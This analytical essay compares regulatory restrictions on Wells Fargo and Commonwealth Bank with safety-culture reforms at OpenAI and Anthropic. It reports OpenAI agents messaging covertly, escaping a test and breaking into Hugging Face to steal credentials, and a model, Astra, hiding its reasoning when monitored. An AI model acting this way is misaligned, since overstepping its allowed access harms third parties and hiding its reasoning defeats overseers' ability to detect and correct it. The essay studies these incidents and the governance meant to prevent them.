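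*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". Managers believed that a bank with such good results must be well run. They paid attention to operational and legal risks mainly after something had gone wrong, and often tolerated delays in fixing problems. The inquiry contrasted this "chronic ease" with the chronic unease that has helped create good safety cultures in other industries.

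Commonwealth Bank's staff trusted each other and valued consensus, so they rarely challenged a colleague's account of a problem, and they excused bad results if the intentions were good. Their courtesy suppressed bad news much as fear had at Wells Fargo. Senior managers' pay seldom fell when customers were harmed. The bank had the best customer satisfaction scores in its industry, but individual complaints did not always reach the people designing its products.

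The panel went beyond the bank's own account of itself by reading board papers, interviewing staff at different levels and surveying employees. It acknowledged that the bank had begun some repairs before the inquiry.

### Capital released in stages

On 1 May 2018 APRA (2018) published the inquiry's report and announced the A$1 billion capital requirement, which would apply until the bank had addressed the recommendations to APRA's satisfaction. The bank also signed an enforceable undertaking, which a regulator can ask a court to enforce. It had 60 days to agree a plan that named an executive responsible for each action. An independent reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, would report to APRA every three months.

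In its first report, Promontory praised the start but warned that the bank's size and entrenched subcultures would make the work difficult. After 15 months it judged 65 of the 156 milestones complete and effective (Hastie, 2019, *CBA on track to meet prudential inquiry requirements*). APRA halved the capital requirement in November 2020 but said substantial work remained to embed the changes. By September 2021 the bank had completed every milestone. Promontory described the shift in the bank's thinking about customers as "little short of transformative" and reported that staff now welcomed challenge in meetings.

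APRA still kept the other A$500 million in place for another year while it checked that the changes would last. The two banks' restrictions ran as follows:

| | Wells Fargo | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Assets capped at about $1.95 trillion | A$1 billion of extra capital |
| Imposed | February 2018 | May 2018 |
| Regulator accepted a plan | After several rejections | June 2018 |
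| First lasting relaxation | June 2025 (cap removed) | November 2020 (halved) |
| Order or undertaking ended | March 2026 | September 2022 |

The capital requirement was by far the milder of the two penalties. It made the bank fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing, but it did not take money from the bank. If the difference in cost was eight percentage points, A$1 billion of extra capital would have cost about A$80 million a year, less than 1% of the bank's annual profit.

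Commonwealth Bank, which had the smaller penalty, finished its repairs first. Wells Fargo probably had more to repair, but the design of the restrictions may also have mattered, because a large penalty can give managers a reason to act without specifying what they should do. Commonwealth Bank had an agreed list of milestones within two months, whereas Wells Fargo spent more than two years trying to produce an acceptable plan.

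APRA later used the same method at Westpac, another large bank, and announced the removal of the last A$500 million of extra required capital after several years of reform (APRA, 2025). In the United States, the OCC imposed an asset cap on TD Bank in 2024 over failures to prevent money laundering.

### How a conditional restriction differs from a fine

A fine punishes past conduct, so a company pays the same amount whether or not it later reforms. The threat of another fine may still encourage reform, but only if managers think regulators are likely to catch them again and the next fine will be large.

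Suppose that reform would cost a bank $4 billion and take two years. The bank has just received a fine of $5 billion, and without reform it faces a one in five chance of another such fine over the next ten years. A conditional restriction instead costs it $2 billion a year until it has reformed. Its expected costs over the ten years would be:

| | Reforms at once | Does not reform |
|---|---|---|
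| Fine | $5bn + $4bn = $9bn | $5bn + (1/5 × $5bn) = $6bn |
| Conditional restriction | (2 × $2bn) + $4bn = $8bn | 10 × $2bn = $20bn |

A bank that looked only at its costs would pay the fine and carry on as before, even though the fine is more than two years under the restriction would cost. Under the restriction, it would reform quickly, because the restriction would cost it $2 billion a year until it did.

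The restriction also shifts the burden of proof to the bank. A regulator has to find misconduct and build a case before it can fine a bank, but a restriction stays in place until the bank shows that its controls work. Managers then have a reason to look for faults themselves, because a fault that an examiner finds first could delay the restriction's removal. Tolstedt had the opposite incentive when she kept the dismissals from the board.

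A cap on growth limits the damage while a bank repairs its controls. Wells Fargo could not extend its weak controls to hundreds of billions of dollars of new business. Investors watched the cap more closely than almost anything else about the bank, so directors heard about it constantly. Penalties on individuals were less consistent. Eight former Wells Fargo executives paid the OCC about $43 million between them, but in 2025 the OCC settled the last three cases for a total of $150,000, after seeking $18.5 million.

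The method has weaknesses that a fine does not. The regulator needs enough skill to judge whether the company has improved, and enough independence to keep the penalty in place if it hasn't. The regulator may also want the company to grow. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve temporarily relaxed Wells Fargo's cap so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. That was reasonable in a crisis, but a company whose growth is useful to the government may expect more exceptions.

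### Compliance or culture

Critics could object that a restriction produces compliance without changing the culture. A bank that is losing billions will do whatever the reviewer checks. It will hold the meetings, complete the forms and close its outstanding problems on time, while its managers still believe that sales matter most. This objection is serious because the inquiry found that Commonwealth Bank's framework for managing operational risk had worked better on paper than in practice.

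Regulators cannot inspect beliefs, but they can verify conduct over several years. They can check whether complaints reach the board, how long problems stay open and whether executives lose pay when customers are harmed. Conduct that lasts long enough can also become a culture, through the same hiring and promotion that entrenched the old one. In seven years a large bank hires thousands of people who have only known the new rules, and it promotes managers who have succeeded under them.

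If that is right, the length of a restriction matters as well as its cost. A bank that could pay to have the restriction lifted in six months would have no time to replace its habits. Banks that lost heavily in the 1998 crisis tended to do so again a decade later, perhaps because no regulator made them prove that they had changed, though their profitable business model is at least as good an explanation.

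Good conduct under a restriction is weak evidence of how a company will behave without one. Regulators can reduce this problem by lifting the restriction in stages. APRA removed half of Commonwealth Bank's extra capital requirement, then watched the bank for almost two years before removing the rest. The Federal Reserve removed Wells Fargo's asset cap nine months before it ended the order. In both cases, the bank had less to lose if its conduct worsened, but it knew the regulator was still watching.

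### The three tests at the two banks

Wells Fargo has probably improved on the reporting test. The Federal Reserve refused for years to lift its restrictions on the bank and then found the bank's risk management effective, so serious problems are now more likely to reach the board than they were under Stumpf. But the union's claims concern the complaints department, where bad news arrives first, and nobody independent has published an assessment of those claims.

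Wells Fargo dropped its branch sales goals before the Federal Reserve capped its assets. This is some evidence that it is willing to make costly decisions, though it was under intense public pressure at the time. Most of its later spending on controls is weaker evidence, because the cap was costing it perhaps $5 billion a year and spending heavily to end it was good business. A better test will come when a profitable product turns out to harm customers and the bank's response won't affect any regulatory restriction.

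Nobody can apply the persistence test to Wells Fargo yet, because the order ended only in March 2026 and Scharf is still in charge, with more power than before.

Commonwealth Bank has had longer to relapse. More than three years after APRA released it, Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) concluded that the bank had sustained the results of its programme. The review found no sign that the old complacency had returned, but warned that continued financial success could make managers less attentive again. The bank commissioned the review and supplied the information for it, and Promontory was in effect checking whether its own earlier approval had held up. Promontory interviewed the bank's representatives over several weeks and watched some committee meetings, a lighter examination than the original inquiry.

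The review offers little evidence on the other two tests. It describes governance that makes problems harder to miss, but doesn't count the warnings staff raised or give an example of a profitable product the bank refused to sell. Another regulator, Australia's communications authority, fined the bank in 2023 for sending marketing emails that broke unsubscribe rules, and fined it more heavily the following year for similar breaches. These offences are minor compared with the earlier scandals, but repeating one within a year of a fine somewhat resembles the bank's old habit of reacting slowly.

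Commonwealth Bank therefore passes half of the persistence test. Its reforms seem to have outlasted the capital requirement, but they had not been tested under a new chief executive when Promontory returned, because Comyn, who took over just before the inquiry reported, was still in the job. His successor will take over a bank with strong profits and no special restriction, roughly the position it was in when it became complacent.

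## Attempts to change OpenAI's safety practices since 2023

No regulator has capped OpenAI's growth as the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's. Pressure on OpenAI to take safety more seriously has come from its own board, its staff, two state attorneys general and, in 2026, embarrassment after its models broke into another company's servers. The board's attempt to remove the chief executive failed within five days. Later pressure led OpenAI to stop silencing former employees, give a board committee the power to halt releases and pause some of its most advanced training. But OpenAI has also weakened or abandoned several safety promises, and in October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers in a way that may discourage others from speaking up.

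### A nonprofit that needed money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to make money for shareholders. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work (Fortune, 2024).

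Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled it and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors.

OpenAI's founding culture therefore combined serious worry about AI with a belief in building it. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) notes that Altman has long argued that releasing AI to the public is the best way to find and correct its flaws early. Schein argues that beliefs harden when experience keeps confirming them, and ChatGPT's huge success after its November 2022 release must have strengthened this belief.

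### The board's removal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. By 22 November Altman was set to return, and three of those four directors had lost their seats.

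The board had all the formal power it needed, but it could not make employees stay, and OpenAI was worth little without them. Employees had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Many sincerely supported Altman, and the board gave the others little reason to take its side.

It is less clear whether the board was trying to make OpenAI safer. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board was at least defending its ability to learn about problems.

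The crisis is good evidence that a board cannot easily remove a popular chief executive when nearly all the staff can leave for a rival. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if directors published proof of a specific danger. The crisis left Altman stronger. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also announced an anonymous hotline for complaints.

### Departures and exit agreements in 2024

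In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that he said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Other former employees told Fortune that the team never received close to the promised share.

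The same month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements.

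This was the quickest success of outside pressure on OpenAI, and the change was easy to make. Until May 2024, silence from former employees was almost no evidence that they were satisfied with the company's safety practices.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it already had a hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on that committee, so he would be helping to judge the work of a company he ran. He left it in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

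### The safety teams that OpenAI broke up

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams to disappear from the organisation chart:

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control AI much smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024, after ten months |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on preparing for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission | Disbanded in early 2026, after 16 months |
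| Preparedness | Assess and contain catastrophic risks | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven members moved to other teams.

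The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Specialists who work alongside engineers may get their warnings heard sooner, but it may be harder to tell who is responsible for stopping a release.

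The experience of NASA and BP suggests that a safety team's independence matters more than its name. If Jain can overrule the people launching products, OpenAI may have lost little by reorganising. But repeated reorganisation forces each new team to establish its authority again.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. Fortune reported that former employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware and filed a court brief opposing the plan. OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment, which gave it a strong reason to proceed. But in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

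The restructuring went ahead that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and OpenAI accepted 20 concessions. Three of them bear directly on safety:

- When deciding about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can demand precautions and halt a release.
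- The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. The committee also caused other delays by asking for more information, and Kolter said the company had not resisted. This evidence is valuable, especially because critics reported it, but nobody has disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why.

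The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only the nonprofit. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the 11 directors now serve the nonprofit alone. Even so, OpenAI could have met the condition with someone less likely to cause it trouble.

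The attorneys general can meet OpenAI's leaders regularly and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But unlike APRA with Commonwealth Bank, they did not require quarterly public reports by an independent reviewer or impose a penalty that OpenAI could end only by improving.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. About 1,200 agents, copies of models working on their own tasks, had found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

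| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start using an internal message board without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the test but advise that stopping it is not required |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

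A team had noticed the agents' messages in May but had not understood them. OpenAI had tools to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but had not run them on these tests. The company realised its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

Employees had therefore noticed many of the warning signs, as workers had at Boeing and DuPont, but OpenAI did not act in time. It was more open afterwards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report described the warnings the company had missed. OpenAI also let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate and publish its findings, and it disclosed separate incidents in which its models had reached the internet during outside organisations' tests.

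### The pause before Astra

OpenAI then made its most expensive safety decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitors flag a likely serious violation and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

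OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it. A company interested only in appearances would probably avoid this recurring cost, which is separate from the 20% that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. "Critical" is the top level of danger in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and launched Astra on 3 September.

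OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents evidence that the extra work helped. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%.

But the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had described Astra as "less monitorable" at its launch. The model also showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it detected that it was being monitored. This makes the reassuring test results less convincing, because a model that can detect a test may behave better during it. OpenAI accepted a delay of several weeks for safety, but it released Astra without being able to monitor it as well as earlier models.

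The episode also exposed gaps in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had meant to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it first, so OpenAI had to devise many of the precautions as it went along. In May 2026 it had also published a separate, narrower framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain notes that this version largely covers models released to customers, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

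### Outside testing

OpenAI has given outsiders access to unreleased models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, it listed the American and British AI safety institutes and three private groups as testers. It gave testers early versions of its o3 model and versions it was considering for launch. It summarises many such tests in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's risks and safeguards.

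OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some testers could use models without the normal safeguards or read the models' chains of thought. No payment depended on the results. However, testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, which could have let the company block unfavorable findings.

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which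 check whether models behave as intended.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily.

Apollo's agreement improves on the 2025 terms in one important way, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That would make it harder for Apollo to publish findings based on interviews, the way Boeing's expert panel did.

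### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish specific allegations.

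Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account of their dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was told orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been discussing with other companies how to keep AI models monitorable, and said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

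Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A frontier lab has good reason to protect its secrets, since a thief could misuse them, and employers often avoid discussing individual cases publicly. But OpenAI gave so few details that its remaining employees cannot easily tell which conduct it punished. Employees who are unsure whether OpenAI dismissed Korbak for breaking a clear rule or for being frank with METR may tell METR less. The dismissals could therefore discourage reporting even if they were justified.

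Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR, but it has not done so. METR is one of the four organisations in the November pilot and is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The pilot also sets written rules for conversations between evaluators and employees, which partly meets the researchers' request for clarity. The researchers also wanted OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns, and to avoid any development that made models harder to monitor.

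### Whether OpenAI is selecting against dissenters

The 2024 departures fit a pattern in which a culture becomes entrenched as employees who disagree with it leave. Leike and Brundage explained their disagreements, and Leike went to Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year, told Fortune that OpenAI's staff working on long-term AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. If a fifth of the team normally left in a year, it would lose six people, not 14. However, Kokotajlo is a critic, and one resignation can prompt others, so the comparison is only suggestive.

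OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He had refused to sign the staff letter supporting Altman and had warned the board in a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI told him it would not have fired him if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information and denied that his warnings led to his dismissal.

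There are also ordinary explanations for the departures. AI researchers can easily find well-paid work elsewhere, and Meta hired at least seven from OpenAI in 2025. By one count, twelve executives left OpenAI in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including several from the commercial side. One had a chronic illness, and another wanted to start something new. People also notice a safety leader's departure more than a sales executive's.

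Selection cannot be the full explanation, because OpenAI has kept hiring people who worry about AI. It recruited its head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. The three also report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing frontier AI development. So many signatures would be surprising if OpenAI had driven out its dissenters, though signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than challenging a particular launch.

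The more plausible worry is that OpenAI tolerates general concern about AI but loses the people who challenge specific decisions. Outsiders could check this by comparing how long safety staff and other researchers stay, and by looking at what happens to employees who formally object to a release, but OpenAI has not published information on either.

### OpenAI's results on the three tests

OpenAI failed the reporting test before the Hugging Face breach, because staff saw warnings for two months and the tests continued. The new monitoring rules should make the same mistake less likely, and the company was unusually frank about its failures. But a monitor only detects what models do. An employee who thinks a launch is unwise still has to speak up, and the October dismissals have probably made that harder.

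OpenAI has made more sacrifices for safety than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It delayed models at its safety committee's request, paused training and took on a permanent monitoring cost. But it also had commercial reasons to be careful, because a second breach could have brought new regulation and disrupted its planned stock-market listing. It also went ahead with the launch despite Astra's reduced monitorability.

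OpenAI cannot yet pass the persistence test, because Altman is still in charge, the pause happened only a few months ago, and senators and the attorneys general are still watching the company closely. Its earlier promises are not encouraging, since the Superalignment team lasted less than a year and Altman's offer of employee-like access became a limited pilot within two months. The safety committee's power to halt releases is more likely to last, because OpenAI agreed to it with two attorneys general and cannot drop it as easily as it reorganised its safety teams.

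## Anthropic's safety commitments under commercial pressure

OpenAI's staff, directors and regulators have pressed its leaders to be more careful. Anthropic's founders intended to be careful from the start, so its case shows whether a founding emphasis on safety lasts once a company becomes very valuable. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, nine months before it sold shares to the public, but kept its existing safeguards.

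### The founders' break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Futurism attributes the departures to OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's money and its growing secrecy. Dario Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason, and says he and his colleagues wanted to follow their own view of how to build AI safely. The founders are still in charge of Anthropic, but they now face far more commercial pressure than OpenAI did in 2020.

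On either account, Anthropic should be a favourable case. Its founders still control it, and Li and colleagues found that a founding imprint can last even after the founders leave.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

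Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

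Anthropic wrote in the policy that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own, because that excuse would lead to a race to the bottom. The policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe.

The promise was never legally binding, because the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up to keep the company to its mission. But Anthropic encouraged people to take the promise seriously. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's work on AI safety, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

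### How the policy changed

The main differences between the first policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are these:

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures; if they fail, withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equally capable models | No general duty to pause |
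| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones | May weigh its risks against those of rivals; board and Trust must approve if this plays a major role |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Make theft expensive for them | Required for the most dangerous capabilities | Recommended for the industry, not promised |
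| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in either situation. Neither will arise while several companies remain close together and at least one is careless.

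Anthropic had already made smaller retreats from its commitments. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for level 4 before it trained level 3 models. On 14 May 2025 it changed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and that month it applied the level 3 safeguards for the first time. A forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

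The timing of one change in 2026 looks worse. Under the 2025 policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had brought the risk of the model pursuing its own goals down to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

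### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. That gave it a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.
- The US government had moved toward promoting AI rather than restricting it.
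- One company might not be able to meet the higher security standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest of them "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision.

The argument about competition is reasonable, but Anthropic knew about it in 2023, when it rejected rivals' conduct as an excuse. The slow progress of regulation was a newer reason. The ambiguity of the tests is the best of the three reasons, because Anthropic could only have learned of it by running them, but it better supports redesigning the thresholds than giving up the pause.

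Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another problem with the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold because doing so could trigger a costly pause. Managers at BP and Alcoa also had reasons to avoid recording events that would count against them. If Anthropic now reports its risks more honestly because it has less to lose by doing so, the change could bring more bad news to light, but it also makes that news less likely to stop anything.

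### Broken promise or honest correction

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 one senior researcher dismissed someone who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. Mowshowitz compares the policy change to an earlier case, in which Anthropic did little to correct the impression that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

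Anthropic defends the change by saying it always reserved the right to revise the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks binding commitments are hard to choose well in a field that changes so fast. But the company had benefited when people read the policy as a firmer commitment, because that reading reassured recruits and outside supporters who worried about AI. Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks it was more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it later, and even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable.

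Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must seek outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, which partly addresses their reservation.

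### What happened to the safeguards themselves

Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards in February 2026, according to Williams and Freund. The old policy had also led the company to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, in order to meet the level 3 standard. Anthropic applied the filters in May 2025 as a precaution, though it had not established that its model was dangerous enough to require them. It still promises to keep protections at least that strong. It also continued to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models after it dropped the old threshold for those reports.

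Anthropic's safety commitments weakened much more than its practices. The two are harder to separate for dangers that have not yet arrived, because so far only the commitments exist. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to security that could withstand state attackers before any model had triggered it, so there was no existing practice to weaken. If a future model needs that security and Anthropic goes ahead without it, its practice will have weakened too.

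The pause commitment may also have improved conduct without Anthropic using it. Anthropic says the old policy forced its teams to treat safeguards as launch requirements. The new policy relies instead on a published list of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. By April 2026 the company had met two of them, one of which was to launch some security research projects. In Hopkins's terms, these two goals measure activity, and meeting them doesn't show that Anthropic's models have become harder to steal.

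### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Earlier studies disagree about whether going public harms a company's culture, but Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no power to change its culture.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided control between a trust and its co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. On almost everything else, one special share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a jointly owned company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can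 do without losing that vote.

The founders' control ends once the joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them.

This arrangement mainly protects the founders, and it protects the culture as long as they want to keep it. It prevents an activist investor from demanding the kind of cuts that Elliott sought at BP, but it protects much less against the founders themselves. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff defeated a board that had full formal power. At Anthropic, the founders and staff together could defeat the Trust by voting. The founders also supported the 2026 policy, so a structure that keeps them in charge could not have preserved the pause commitment.

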